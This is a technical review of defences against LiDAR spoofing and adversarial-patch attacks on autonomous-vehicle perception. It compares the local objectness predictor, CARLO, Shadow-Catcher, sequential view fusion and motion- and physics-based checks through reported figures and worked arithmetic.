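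KITTI already contains boxes drawn by people, so a program can produce all the labels from them without extra labelling by hand. The team calls this self-supervised learning and compares it to training a language model to fill in missing words. The comparison is a little generous, because a language model can learn from raw text, while the predictor depends on human labels. Training also needs no examples of attacks, because the examples labelled 0 are ordinary road, walls and vegetation, and the predictor learns to separate objects from this background.

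The network takes exactly 1,024 points per pillar. If a pillar has more, the program selects 1,024 at random, and if it has fewer, it fills the remaining places with zeros. Seven numbers describe each point:

- dx and dy, its horizontal position relative to the centre of the pillar
- x, y and z, its position relative to the sensor
- the strength of the reflection
- its depth, √(x² + y² + z²)

Depth adds no new information, because the network could calculate it from x, y and z. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless report that a version without it was much worse at telling fakes from real objects. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much the feature helps.

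The network has to infer density from the points, since density is not one of the seven numbers. The slides by Xiao and colleagues therefore describe density as an implicit feature and depth as an explicit one. How easily the network can infer density depends on its architecture, and the team tried two. Standard PointNet processes each point separately and then keeps only the largest value of each feature, so ten identical points have the same effect as one. It cannot count points directly, though it can register how much of the pillar they cover. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours, which gives it more direct information about spacing. Both versions worked in the team's tests, so a direct count does not seem to be essential.

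Most of a scene is background, and a network could score well in training by answering 0 nearly every time. The team therefore discards background pillars at random until there are at most 1.5 for every object pillar. It also trains with the focal loss, which reduces the influence of easy examples:

FL = −α (1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and the team sets α to 1 and γ to 2. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.1² × 0.105, or about 0.001. If p is 0.3, it is 0.7² × 1.204, or about 0.59. The second loss is about 560 times the first, while under the ordinary logarithmic loss it would be only about 11 times as large. Training therefore concentrates on pillars for which p is low, which probably include the sparse edges of distant or partly hidden objects.

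### The vote among pillars

Once trained, the predictor scores each pillar 1 if it predicts that the pillar is part of a real object, and 0 otherwise. For each box that the detector reports, the defence calculates the share of the pillars in the box that scored 1. It deletes the box if this share is at or below a threshold B.

Suppose the detector reports a car 7 metres ahead, and its box covers 12 pillars. The predictor scores 5 of them as real, so the share is 5/12, or 0.42. The share must exceed the threshold B, so with B set to 0.5, the defence deletes the car. It would also delete the car if 6 pillars were scored as real, but would keep it with 7. If B were 0.6, the car would need 8.

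The vote makes the defence less sensitive to single errors. A real car can lose several pillars because they contain only a few points at the edge of the box, and a fake can have one or two convincing parts. Xiao and colleagues tried values of B from 0.2 to 0.6 with the PointRCNN detector in normal driving. With the PointNet version of the predictor, precision on cars rose from 76.5% to 80.0% as B increased, and average precision stayed close to 76%. The stricter boundary removed more of the detector's own mistakes without losing many real cars.

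Pedestrians benefit less from voting. A pedestrian's box is usually less than a metre across and covers one to four pillars, depending on its position on the grid. If it covers two and B is 0.5, both have to score 1, so a single error deletes the box. Precision on pedestrians was highest at a boundary of 0.3 and declined slightly above it. The team reported average precision only for cars, so the results don't show how many real pedestrians the stricter settings deleted.

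Distance also makes the vote less reliable. At 25 to 30 metres the average car returns 117 points, or about 10 for each of 12 pillars. A nearby fake with 200 points has more, at 17 per pillar, so the predictor has to accept distant parts that would be suspicious at close range. Xiao and colleagues report in their slides that only 16.53% of the predictor's false positives were within 20 metres. They consider the distant errors tolerable because the vehicle has time to correct them as it approaches.

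### Retraining the detector on the sensor's own view

Sun and colleagues had already tried to build physical knowledge into a network in 2020. Their design, sequential view fusion, changes the detector itself. It uses the front view, an image of the scene from the sensor's position in which each point's row and column come from the direction of its laser pulse:

column = ⌊arctan(y/x) / Δθ⌋

row = ⌊arctan(z/√(x² + y²)) / Δφ⌋

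The brackets mean rounding down, and Δθ and Δφ are again the angles between neighbouring pulses. In this front-view image, a hidden car appears next to the object that hides it. The image also shows a real car as a compact patch, while the points of a fake are scattered among background points. The front view therefore gives a detector the evidence it needs to reject the fake.

Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of MV3D and MVF, older designs that also used this view, to how they merge the views. Each design processes the views in similar network branches, then stacks or averages the outputs. Training determines how much each branch matters, and the designs came to rely mostly on the view from above or the 3D view.

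The front view helped only a little with ordinary driving scenes. On clean data, average precision on cars of moderate difficulty was 76.87 for PointPillars, 77.12 for the rebuilt MV3D and 79.15 for the rebuilt MVF. Because the benefit was small, training probably did little to make the networks rely on the front view.

Sequential view fusion processes the views one after another instead of in parallel. A network first scores each point in the front view by how likely it is to belong to a vehicle. The program adds this score to the point's 3D coordinates, and a conventional detector uses both to draw boxes. The first network does not have to separate one car from the next, which is difficult in the front view because objects overlap and look smaller farther away. The points of a fake car already have low scores when they reach the detector.

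The defence did better than CARLO against the same attack. With the full budget of 200 points, the attack success rate fell from more than 95% to below 4.5% on both PointPillars and PointRCNN. Across all budgets it averaged about 2.3%, compared with 5.5% for CARLO. When the team applied points optimised by Adv-LiDAR, the first network gave them average scores below 0.08, while points on real vehicles averaged about 0.73. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* independently rebuilt the design with PointPillars and also found that far fewer attacks succeeded close to the vehicle.

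In normal driving, the defence lowered average precision on cars of moderate difficulty from 76.87 to 74.12 for PointPillars and from 78.58 to 76.56 for PointRCNN. Sun and colleagues explain that the first network's scores were distributed differently in the training scenes and in new ones, so the detector learned to rely on scores that later changed. They expect better training to recover the loss. Hau and colleagues were more concerned and argued that missing real objects could be more dangerous than the attack.

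The need for retraining has also discouraged other researchers from testing sequential view fusion. *You Can't See Me* (2022), a study of removal attacks, evaluated CARLO instead because sequential view fusion would have required a new model for pedestrians. Xiao and colleagues left it out of their comparison for a similar reason. They trained their predictor in 0.41 hours with PointNet and 0.77 hours with DGCNN, and estimated that sequential view fusion would take 1.2 to 5 hours, based on how long the detectors normally take to train. They acknowledge that a few hours would hardly deter a vehicle manufacturer. The predictor's more useful advantage is that it can work with several detectors once trained. Because they left out sequential view fusion, there is no direct comparison of the two learned defences under the same attacks.

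### What training gives a network a reason to learn

Both designs address the same gap in ordinary training. A scan shows a car's distance and number of points, but training on genuine scenes does not teach a detector to check whether the points are too few for that distance, because every labelled car in those scenes is real.

*Point Density-Aware Voxels for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (Hu, Kuai and Waslander, 2022) offers more direct evidence from a detector designed for ordinary driving. Hu, Kuai and Waslander observed that existing detectors largely ignored point density and its predictable relationship with distance. They gave the part of their detector that scores confidence the information needed to learn this relationship, namely the position of the box and the logarithm of the number of points inside it. On the Waymo driving dataset, these extra inputs raised the detection score by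 0.23 points for pedestrians and 0.74 for cyclists, but lowered it by 0.01 for vehicles.

The team did not test attacks, so the detector might have learned the relation even though its score for vehicles did not change. But if a feature barely changes the score, training does little to make the detector use it. Adding attacks to the training data might not fix this either, since the 100 fakes that Sun and colleagues used reduced the attack success rate only modestly. Some training methods may even make the detector less likely to learn the relation, as Zhang and colleagues suspect of the pasted objects.

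Sequential view fusion makes the detector rely more on physics by changing the order of its inputs. The first network receives only the front view, so it cannot use the view from above. Detection suffered more when Sun and colleagues blanked out this network's scores than when they blanked out the front view in older designs. The local objectness predictor changes the task instead. Its network receives one pillar at a time, so it cannot recognise a whole car from a fragment elsewhere in the box. It has to predict whether the points in that pillar, at that depth, look like part of an object.

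### Sensor physics or the look of KITTI

Xiao and colleagues say that their predictor models the relation between depth and density, but the task does not require it to. A network could separate objects from background using simpler differences, such as cars rising above the ground and roads being flat.

A rough calculation suggests that the predictor may also reject many fakes because their pillars still look like road. Hau and colleagues counted 859 points on a 2-metre square of nearby ground, or about 215 for each pillar. A fake with 200 points spread over 12 pillars adds about 17 to each. Even if every false point replaced a road point, more than 90% of the original road points would remain, whereas a real car blocks most of the pulses that would have reached the ground beneath it. The total number of points is a poor guide, because a pillar has about 170 with a real car and about 215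 with a fake. The heights of the points are much more informative.

That would also be a useful physical test, but closer to CARLO's check for passing light than to a relation between depth and density. It could also explain how the network handles partly hidden cars. The network doesn't receive points from the object in front, because they are in a different pillar. But an object that hides part of a car also hides the road beneath that part, so the pillar is nearly empty. The road is still visible under a fake copied from a partly hidden car.

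The attack of Sun and colleagues nearly tests what the network has learned, because the points it moves keep the shapes of genuine cars but have the wrong density for their new distance. A predictor that stops this attack must be using more than the shape of car parts, but it could be using either the density or the road points still visible under the fake car. An experimenter could separate these explanations by deleting the road points under a fake, or by thinning out a real car without moving it. Xiao and colleagues report neither experiment.

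Other parts of the design tie the predictor to its training data. Its inputs include each point's absolute position, so the network could learn to expect objects where they are common in KITTI, such as in the lane ahead or along the kerb. It could also learn the typical reflection strengths of cars in Karlsruhe. Xiao and colleagues attribute the predictor's good results on cars partly to their size, because large boxes supply many training pillars. A general law should carry over to smaller objects with fewer examples, so this explanation better fits a network that learns what car parts look like.

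The predictor may also work less well on a sensor it wasn't trained on. A predictor trained on KITTI learns from a 64-beam Velodyne, while the 128-beam LiDAR that Degenstein and colleagues measured has its own curve, which bends at 13 metres. Xiao and colleagues report that their defence also had an advantage on scans they collected with a 128-beam Velodyne, which is encouraging. A stricter test would be to train the predictor on one sensor and run it unchanged on another with a different beam layout. If the predictor failed, a manufacturer could retrain it in less than an hour on a dataset the size of KITTI, but would first need scans from the new sensor with boxes drawn around the real objects.

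## Rules and the learned model tested on the same attacks

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues tested their local objectness predictor and four earlier defences on the same fake cars. No other published experiment appears to compare the predictor with CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, so the case for learned LiDAR defences over hand-written rules depends heavily on how fair this comparison was.

### The 2023 comparison

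The team attacked three detectors, PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, on KITTI scenes, using adapted versions of Adv-LiDAR and Yang's printed object, and copies of partly hidden cars. The attacker could place up to 200 points anywhere, with any reflection strength, and aimed to fake a car 5 to 10 metres ahead. The team compared the learned model with CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and two general-purpose filters: statistical outlier removal and random sampling, which discards points at random to try to break up a carefully arranged fake.

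At settings that reduced detection performance by about the same amount, the predictor removed at least 70% of the fake cars in most cases, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30%. When the reductions weren't matched, outlier removal sometimes stopped slightly more fakes than the predictor, by less than 5 percentage points. It presumably removed far more than 30% in those cases, but it left the detector with lower precision.

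The team's plots show defence effectiveness as one minus the attack success rate, so attacks that would have failed anyway count as successes for the defence. On EPNet, a detector that combines LiDAR with camera images, the copied cars succeeded 44.39% of the time without any defence, so a defence that did nothing would score 55.61%. With the predictor running, the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 2.67%, which is a large improvement even allowing for that baseline.

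The table below gives results for cars in per cent, and each range covers all the settings the team reported.

| Defence | Average precision, clean PointPillars (72.34 undefended) | Precision, clean PointPillars (78.99 undefended) | Average precision under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 72.33 | 79.14 | Below 70 on PointRCNN |
| Outlier removal | 70.58–71.20 | 78.86–78.91 | Below the predictor |
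| CARLO, penetration ratio only | 69.80–72.02 | 75.77–78.31 | Below 70 on PointRCNN |
| CARLO, free-space ratio only | 67.92–72.03 | 75.06–78.00 | Below 70 on PointRCNN |
| Shadow-Catcher | 50.58–79.47 | 70.25–77.31 | Sometimes slightly above the predictor |
| Local objectness predictor | 72.73–73.63 | 81.77–83.90 | Above 70 on PointRCNN |

Average precision is a weak measure of security here, because the copied cars lowered it only from 72.34 to 70.06 on PointPillars with no defence.

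On clean data, the predictor raised average precision on all three detectors by 0.33 to 1.71 points, and precision by about 3 to 7 points, because it deleted some of their false detections. CARLO and outlier removal lowered both scores for every detector at every setting.

### Where a rule did as well or better

Outlier removal worked best on PointPillars, and CARLO worked best against copied cars, the attack it was designed to stop. Guesmi and Shafique likewise describe CARLO as protection against basic spoofing close in front of the vehicle. The predictor's main advantage was that it performed well on all three detectors and against all three attacks.

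Shadow-Catcher achieved the highest average precision of any defence on clean data, 79.47 at a threshold of 0.6. This is nearly 6 points above the predictor's best result, a difference that Xiao and colleagues call slight. Shadow-Catcher can only delete boxes, so it probably scored higher by removing many false ones. Those boxes probably had low confidence scores, because precision among the confident boxes went down.

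At the threshold of 0.2 that Hau and colleagues had chosen, average precision fell by almost 22 points to 50.58. The 6.9% false alarm rate they had measured seems too low to explain that loss, but their test used boxes drawn by people, which fit better than a detector's.

The two papers also describe Shadow-Catcher's score differently. Hau and colleagues weight the points in the shadow region behind an object, while Xiao and colleagues describe a score based on points inside the object's box. Xiao and colleagues also don't mention Shadow-Catcher's second stage, a classifier. If their code matched this description, they tested a defence other than Shadow-Catcher.

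Random sampling was a weak baseline. Xiao and colleagues describe it as keeping M points from the scan, and they set M to 500. A KITTI scan has roughly 100,000 points, so keeping only 500 would leave the detector unable to find most objects, yet average precision changed by only 0.01. They probably removed 500 points instead, which would take about one point from a fake object made of 200.

### Why CARLO did so much worse than in 2020

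Sun and colleagues reported that CARLO cut the average attack success rate from around 80% to 5.5%, stopping about 93% of the attacks that would have worked. In the 2023 comparison, which did not test the same thing, no earlier defence stopped even 30% of such attacks with a similar loss of detection performance.

| | Sun and colleagues, 2020 | Xiao and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the checks | Penetration ratio settles clear cases, free-space ratio settles the rest | Each check runs alone |
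| Free-space ratio | Share of cells that a laser pulse crossed | Based on whether each cell contains points |
| Cut-offs | Fitted to genuine cars and simulated fakes | Fixed at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 |
| Main attacks | Copied and simulated sparse cars | Copied cars and adaptations of two other attacks |
| Distance of the fake | 5–8 m | 5–10 m |

Running the penetration ratio alone probably weakened it. In the earlier example of a 60-point fake, 2,040 of 2,100 pulses landed behind the box, giving a ratio of 0.97. But if the detector draws the box a few centimetres too low, the box also includes the road surface. A car 4 metres long and 1.6 metres wide covers 6.4 square metres of road, which, based on counts by Hau and colleagues, returns about 1,375 points at this distance. Those points now fall inside the box, leaving 665 behind it, and the ratio drops to 665/2,100, or 0.32. This is below even the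 lowest cut-off, 0.6, so the fake would go undetected. In the original design, the free-space check would have caught many such cases.

The free-space check does not have this weakness, because a pulse that reaches the road under a fake car still passes through the car's bounding box. In 2020 the check still worked when the boxes had typical errors, so on its own it should have been about as effective as the full version of CARLO, only slower. Separating the two checks therefore does not explain the free-space check's poor results in 2023.

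The different definition of free space could explain it, because the inside of a real car contains no points either. A car 1.5 metres tall with the same footprint fills about 614 cells of the size CARLO uses. The LiDAR mainly sees one side and one end, about 134 cells in total, so roughly three-quarters of the car's cells are empty. A rule that deleted every box with more than 60% empty cells would delete nearly every real car.

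However, the results on clean data do not fit this reading. At a cut-off of 0.6, average precision on PointPillars fell only from 72.34 to 67.92. If the rule measured the share of cells that contain points, hardly any box would reach 0.6, and the score would not have changed. Unless the team used much larger cells, its code was probably closer to the original than its description was.

The choice of attacks may matter more. Most of the fakes that got past CARLO in 2020 did so because the detector had drawn a badly fitting box. Copied cars keep the shape of a real car, while the other two attacks adjust their points to raise the detector's confidence, and Yang's attack also enlarges the box. Those two attacks may well produce more badly fitting boxes, which would agree with CARLO's better result against copied cars, but nobody has measured the fit. Running the original two-stage code on the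 2023 fakes would show how much of the gap comes from the attacks rather than the reconstruction.

The same team designed the predictor, reimplemented the methods it was compared with, and chose the settings for all of them. This is normal in the field and does not suggest bad faith, but people usually understand their own method better and spend more time tuning it.

### Tests by other teams

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* confirmed CARLO's close-range results, but this confirmation is only partly independent because two of the paper's five authors, Yulong Cao and Z. Morley Mao, had also worked on CARLO. The paper also found that CARLO was less reliable on real objects that were farther away.

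CARLO did much worse in another test that Cao and Mao took part in. In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) used it as a baseline for their own defence, which follows points over time. They ran CARLO on nuScenes, a dataset recorded with a 32-beam LiDAR. It flagged 47.2% of the clean scans and 48.0% of the scans that contained a dense fake car of up to 200 points, so it was almost useless for telling attacked scans from clean ones.

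These figures are percentages of scans, while Sun and colleagues counted objects. If a scan contains ten objects and CARLO's errors on them are independent, wrongly rejecting 6.2% of objects would flag 47% of clean scans. The false alarm rate per object may therefore have been moderate.

By the same arithmetic, if 47.2% of scans would raise an alarm anyway, a detection rate of 48.0% implies that CARLO recognised only about 1.5% of the dense fakes. One likely reason is that a 32-beam sensor receives fewer points from a real car than KITTI's 64-beam sensor does, so 200 false points fill more of a car's outline.

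CARLO did better with sparse fakes of up to 64 points, the kind it was designed to detect. It flagged 54.4% of those scans against 47.9% of clean ones, which implies it recognised about 12% of the fakes. But Cho and colleagues report that this attack fooled the detector in fewer than 21% of attempts. If they kept the failed attempts in the test, CARLO often had no fake box to check, and it may have caught more than half of the fakes that fooled the detector.

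Cho and colleagues mentioned the predictor but did not test it. *You Can't See Me* found that CARLO caused PointPillars to miss more real objects. This agrees with the 2023 comparison but not with the small improvement Sun and colleagues had reported.

No independent team appears to have repeated the predictor's tests as of December 2026. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a software framework that runs attacks on the PointPillars and SECOND detectors, could make repeating them easier. It already works with KITTI scenes and offers attacks both with and without access to the detector's internals.

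### Running time

Sun and colleagues gave CARLO's average running time as 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle. Xiao and colleagues measured 503 milliseconds per scan for the penetration check and 2,463 for the free-space check, including about 60 for the detector. Much of the gap arises because a scan contains several vehicles and the re-test did not use the fast penetration check to avoid running the slow free-space check. At the original speeds, five vehicles would take about 43 milliseconds with the full version of CARLO and 500 with the free-space check alone. The free-space check in the re-test still took nearly five times as long as this 500-millisecond estimate, perhaps because of its code or because it checked more boxes.

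The results for Shadow-Catcher agree better. It added 29 milliseconds per scan in the re-test. Hau and colleagues reported 4.4 milliseconds for each genuine car, so 29 milliseconds is what six or seven would take.

The predictor was initially too slow for a vehicle. Processing a scan took 1,341 milliseconds with the PointNet version and 1,589 with DGCNN, while a typical LiDAR produces a new scan every 100 milliseconds. The PointNet version also raised graphics memory use from 1,477 to 2,283 megabytes, though outlier removal needed 5,827.

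This first version scored every pillar in the scene. When the team built the predictor into Apollo, it scored only pillars that contained points and overlapped a reported box, and it processed them in batches. This cut the added time to 9.12 milliseconds per scan, which is plausible because, by a rough count, an area of 70 by 80 metres has 5,600 pillars, while five cars with 12 pillars each have 60. Apollo's detection rate fell from 29.97 to 23.54 scans per second, still more than twice the scan rate of a typical LiDAR.

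Xiao and colleagues do not report similar tuning for CARLO, so their measurements do not show that the predictor is inherently faster. All three defences can probably run fast enough if engineers implement them carefully.

### False alarms over many scans

Even a low false alarm rate produces many errors when a vehicle checks every object in every scan. Suppose ten real objects are in view, the LiDAR scans ten times a second, and the defence has the 6.9% false alarm rate that Hau and colleagues measured for Shadow-Catcher's first stage:

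10 objects × 10 scans × 0.069 = 6.9 false alarms per second

That is 414 errors a minute. If they were independent, 51% of scans would contain at least one, since 1 − 0.931¹⁰ = 0.51. Shadow-Catcher's classifier would correct some of them before the software deleted an object.

The effect on driving depends on whether the errors persist from scan to scan. Most of Shadow-Catcher's false alarms occur when a larger object stands behind a smaller one, and a pedestrian standing in front of a parked van in one scan is almost certainly still there in the next, a tenth of a second later. These errors should therefore persist, whereas independent errors would make a different object disappear from each scan. CARLO's errors on distant cars and the predictor's errors on cars with few points should also persist, because distance and point density change gradually.

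The following table shows how much this matters. It gives the chance that a defence flags a particular real object in every one of 6 or 60 consecutive scans, starting from a given scan. The overall false alarm rate is 6.9% in every row.

| Chance that a flagged object is flagged again in the next scan | 6 scans in a row | 60 scans in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9% (independent errors) | About 1 in 9 million | Practically zero |
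| 90% | 1 in 25 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 99% | 1 in 15 | 1 in 26 |

None of the three teams reports how often a false alarm repeats in the next scan. KITTI includes continuous recordings, so measuring this would not require new data.

### Whether tracking makes wrong deletions tolerable

Xiao and colleagues argue that occasional wrong deletions are acceptable because the tracker starts a track after six detections in a row and ends it only after 60 misses. They add that errors on distant objects matter little, and calculate that the predictor has less than a 0.1% chance of missing a distant object in several consecutive frames.

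The paper does not show this calculation. If "several" means six and the errors are independent, any false alarm rate below about 32% would meet the 0.1% limit, because 0.32⁶ is roughly 0.001. Even a poor defence would then pass. If errors tend to repeat, the false alarm rate for a single scan is not enough to calculate the risk.

Keeping an object in memory also leaves its current position uncertain, because the tracker has to predict it from earlier movement while detections are missing. At 30 frames a second, 60 frames last two seconds. If the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared during that time, it ends up 10 metres closer than a prediction based on constant speed. With a LiDAR that scans ten times a second, the same 60-frame limit would allow predictions to continue for six seconds.

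When the defence wrongly rejects a new object, the tracker has no existing track to rely on. With a 6.9% false alarm rate and independent errors, a real object has a 65% chance of passing the check in all of its first six scans. On average it would need 7.8 scans instead of six, a delay of about 0.2 seconds, which is acceptable in most situations. But if a child steps out in front of a parked van and the defence keeps rejecting the child because of the van, the tracker may not start a track until the child has moved clear of the van.

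Some of the predictor's false positives were very close to the vehicle, where a mistake leaves the least time to react. According to conference slides by Xiao and colleagues, 16.53% of all its false positives were within 20 metres and 12.95% were within 10 metres. The slides do not give the number of real objects at each distance, so these shares are not error rates.

The tracker should also help a weaker defence. A fake becomes a tracked obstacle only if it survives six scans in a row. If a defence removed 30% of fakes in each scan independently, 12% would survive all six, compared with 0.07% for a defence that removed 70%. Real attacks would succeed more often than this, because an attacker can inject the same convincing points in every scan.

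The argument for tolerating wrong deletions is therefore reasonable for brief errors on objects the vehicle is already tracking, but not for errors that last for seconds.

### Simulated drives with Apollo

Xiao and colleagues also installed the predictor in Apollo 6.0.0 and ran the complete driving system in the LGSVL simulator, on two roads with random traffic. They attacked it by injecting copied cars. The predictor reduced the attack success rate from 53.66% to 0%. In one drive without the predictor, the fake car remained on Apollo's display after the tracker had processed it, which supports the team's view that injected objects can survive tracking.

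Precision rose from 8.33% to 100%. At 8.33%, only about one in twelve of the objects Apollo reported was real, and the rest were fakes or other false detections. The team says that the real obstacles remained in place, but the test had so few of them that it is a weak check for whether real objects are wrongly deleted.

To test whether the attack changed how the vehicle drove, the team injected five fakes into 15 recorded drives. They chose fakes that had already fooled Apollo or another detector for at least one frame. Even so, Apollo braked harshly in only 2 of the 15 drives without the predictor, and in none with it.

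Braking counted as harsh only if the vehicle came to a stop in less than one second with no real obstacle ahead. On a dry road, a car can lose roughly 32 km/h in a second, so an emergency stop from 50 km/h would take too long to count, unless the planning software commanded harder braking than the brakes could deliver. This strict definition may have excluded some dangerous stops.

Fifteen drives are also too few to show that the predictor reduced harsh braking. If it had no effect and the true rate stayed at 2 in 15, the chance of seeing no harsh stops in 15 drives would still be 12%. With the predictor, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 18%. The drives were not fully independent, because they shared five fakes.

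The team did not run CARLO or Shadow-Catcher in Apollo, so the drives cannot show whether the learned defence is safer on the road than a rule. A larger test could include all three defences, along with pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that a defence keeps harsh braking below 1% of drives, a team would need 299 independent drives with no harsh braking.

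## Checking how objects move and whether views agree

CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the local objectness predictor check each scan separately. A vehicle can also use its earlier scans, the behaviour of surrounding traffic and, often, the outputs of several networks that process the same image. An injected car can have a convincing shape but appear suddenly in an open lane, and a car that a patch has disguised as a pedestrian still moves like a car. Several defences look for such contradictions, usually by combining a network trained on ordinary driving with a simple hand-written rule that compares its output with the detector's.

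### Objects without a past

You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, treat motion as a physical invariant. Their defence, 3D-TC2, runs a motion-prediction network called MotionNet alongside the object detector. MotionNet uses only the previous 20 scans, about one second of driving, to predict a top-down map of the current scene, with each cell labelled as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other or background. 3D-TC2 then lays the detector's boxes over this map and flags any box in which the most common cell label differs from the detector's label.

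Suppose a box covers 100 cells. If the box contains a real car close to the vehicle, MotionNet labels about 85 of the cells as vehicle, and the two networks agree. If an attacker has just injected the car, the earlier scans show an empty road, so MotionNet labels most of the cells as background.

The team injected fake objects of up to 200 points each into 362 nuScenes scans, one scan at a time. Of the fake cars, 353 fooled PointPillars, and 3D-TC2 caught 348 of those. It did much worse on pedestrians, which You and colleagues attribute to MotionNet's lower accuracy on small objects. It caught 95% of fake cyclists with PointPillars, but that figure is misleading. In normal driving, only 12 of the 989 cells inside nearby cyclist boxes had the matching label, so the rule would flag nearly every cyclist, real or fake. That makes its 46% detection rate with SECOND hard to explain.

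3D-TC2 also depends on how well the detector draws its boxes. ADoPT, the defence of Cho and colleagues, avoids boxes and follows the points themselves. For each pair of successive scans, it fits a small neural network that estimates how far every point has moved. It does this from scratch while the vehicle is driving, so this step needs no training data. The fit minimises:

L = L_chamfer + 2 × L_coherence

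The first term is the chamfer distance between the moved points and the next scan. The second is a penalty that grows when points in the same cluster move differently. Without this penalty, false points in the new scan can pull genuine points towards them and distort the estimate.

ADoPT then moves the points from the last ten scans to where they should be now and merges them with the new scan. It groups the merged points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an old point. What remains comes only from the new scan, and if enough remains, ADoPT flags the scan.

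Cho and colleagues compared the two defences on the attacked scans that You's team had made. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Clean scans flagged | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6 | 98.3 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| ADoPT | 4.5 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 95.2 |

ADoPT does better than 3D-TC2 on small objects and false alarms. It caught 85.4% of sparse fake cars of up to 64 points and flagged 9.3% of clean scans, while 3D-TC2 with SECOND caught 84.2% and flagged 16.3%.

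These results somewhat overstate ADoPT's performance, because the team chose its clustering settings by comparing clean and attacked scans and used different settings for each attack. A vehicle would not know which attack to expect. A cluster needed at least 17 points no more than 0.25 metres apart for dense fakes, and 9 points up to 0.75 metres apart for sparse ones. Although ADoPT needs no attack data to estimate motion, its criteria for what counts as suspicious depend on such data.

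Speed is a bigger obstacle. ADoPT takes 2.1 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h covers 29 metres. It can run in 0.7 seconds while keeping about 87% of its original accuracy. 3D-TC2 takes about 24 milliseconds with PointPillars.

### Motion that does not fit the label

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) applies a related idea to cameras. Its defence, PercepGuard, targets patches that change an object's label, such as a pattern on a screen that makes the detector report a car as a person. PercepGuard passes each tracked object's boxes to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The network predicts the object's class using only each box's horizontal and vertical position, height and width. A hand-written rule raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

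The team trained the network on genuine tracks of about 5,000 objects in five classes from BDD100K, a set of dashcam videos from the United States. In these tracks, pedestrians have tall, narrow boxes that drift towards the edge of the image as the vehicle approaches, while a car driving ahead stays near the centre. Like the local objectness predictor, PercepGuard models real objects, but it learns their movement and proportions instead of their points.

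It wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects and caught more than 99% of patched cars when the attacker did not try to evade the defence. Accuracy levelled off after about five frames, which Man and colleagues equate with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos have only five frames a second, so five frames cover most of a second. At 30 frames a second, an object moves only a sixth as far between frames, so the network would probably have to skip frames or be retrained at the new rate.

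The boxes alone can be ambiguous. When one car follows another at 30 miles an hour, the car in front barely moves in the image, much like a pedestrian seen from a stationary car. The team therefore trained another version that also receives the vehicle's own speed. In road tests with a monitor or projector displaying false images on a truck, it detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses happened at 2 miles an hour, a plausible walking speed.

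The source of the training data also affects what the network learns. When the team trained it in a driving simulator and tested it on BDD100K, the false alarm rate rose to 17%. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked tracks and reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.781. The rates that Man and colleagues reported would give an F1 score of about 0.97 with equal numbers of clean and attacked tracks. The later team had to construct its own tracks, which may explain part of the difference.

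PercepGuard has little evidence of an attack when the object's motion remains plausible. It flagged an average of 2.8% of such attacks in *FlyTrap* (2025), and 4 of 400 scenes in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), where the attacker only shifted boxes slightly. It also cannot detect removal attacks, because an object that the detector misses has no track to check. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence by using pose estimation to check an object's parts as well as its track.

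### Size, texture, behaviour and surroundings

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, combine several kinds of evidence so that a patch has to change more than one of them. A trained network first estimates a 3D box for each object in the camera image. PhySense then gathers four kinds of evidence:

- **Size:** the defence compares the box's dimensions with those of known objects in each class.
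- **Texture:** a trained classifier examines eight small regions of the object's surface.
- **Behaviour:** a recurrent network recognises actions such as turning left. The team trained it on 13,857 labelled examples, and hand-written constraints rule out actions that contradict the measured motion.
- **Interactions:** hand-written rules describe how road users respond to one another, for example when a vehicle gives way to a cyclist.

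To find interactions, the program predicts where two objects' paths will cross and when each will arrive there. It treats the objects as interacting if both will arrive soon and at nearly the same time, or if the areas in which they might collide overlap.

PhySense considers the labels of all objects together and looks for the combination with the highest score:

score = Σₖ [Σ_f p(yₖ | f) + w₁(yₖ) × Σ_b p_b(k)] + Σ w₂(yₖ, yⱼ)

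Here yₖ is the proposed label for object k. The first sum inside the brackets adds the probability of that label given the object's size and texture. The second adds the probabilities of behaviours associated with the label. The final sum covers pairs of interacting objects. Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂, so behaviour can count for more in one class than in another. If the winning label differs from the detector's, PhySense raises an alarm and suggests the winning label as a correction.

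Suppose a patch makes the detector label a car as a person. The object is still four metres long, the surface around the patch looks like metal, and the driver behind keeps the distance drivers usually keep from a car. "Car" therefore scores higher than "person".

On nuScenes, KITTI and simulated videos, PhySense caught more than 99% of misclassified objects and suggested the right label for at least 98%. It wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine objects on nuScenes and in the simulator, but none on KITTI. In many of its mistakes, it confused cars with trucks, which matters little for driving. It ran in 37 milliseconds on average. In a driving test with a Tesla Model 3, its accuracy was slightly lower because passing objects sometimes blocked the camera's view.

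Size was the most useful evidence. When the team removed it and retrained the system, the share of correct labels fell from 98.3% to 70.2%. The share fell to 83.3% without behaviour, 87.0% without texture and 88.6% without interactions. Size, which can be measured without an object's history, therefore contributed more than movement did, at least against patches that change an object's label without changing its apparent dimensions.

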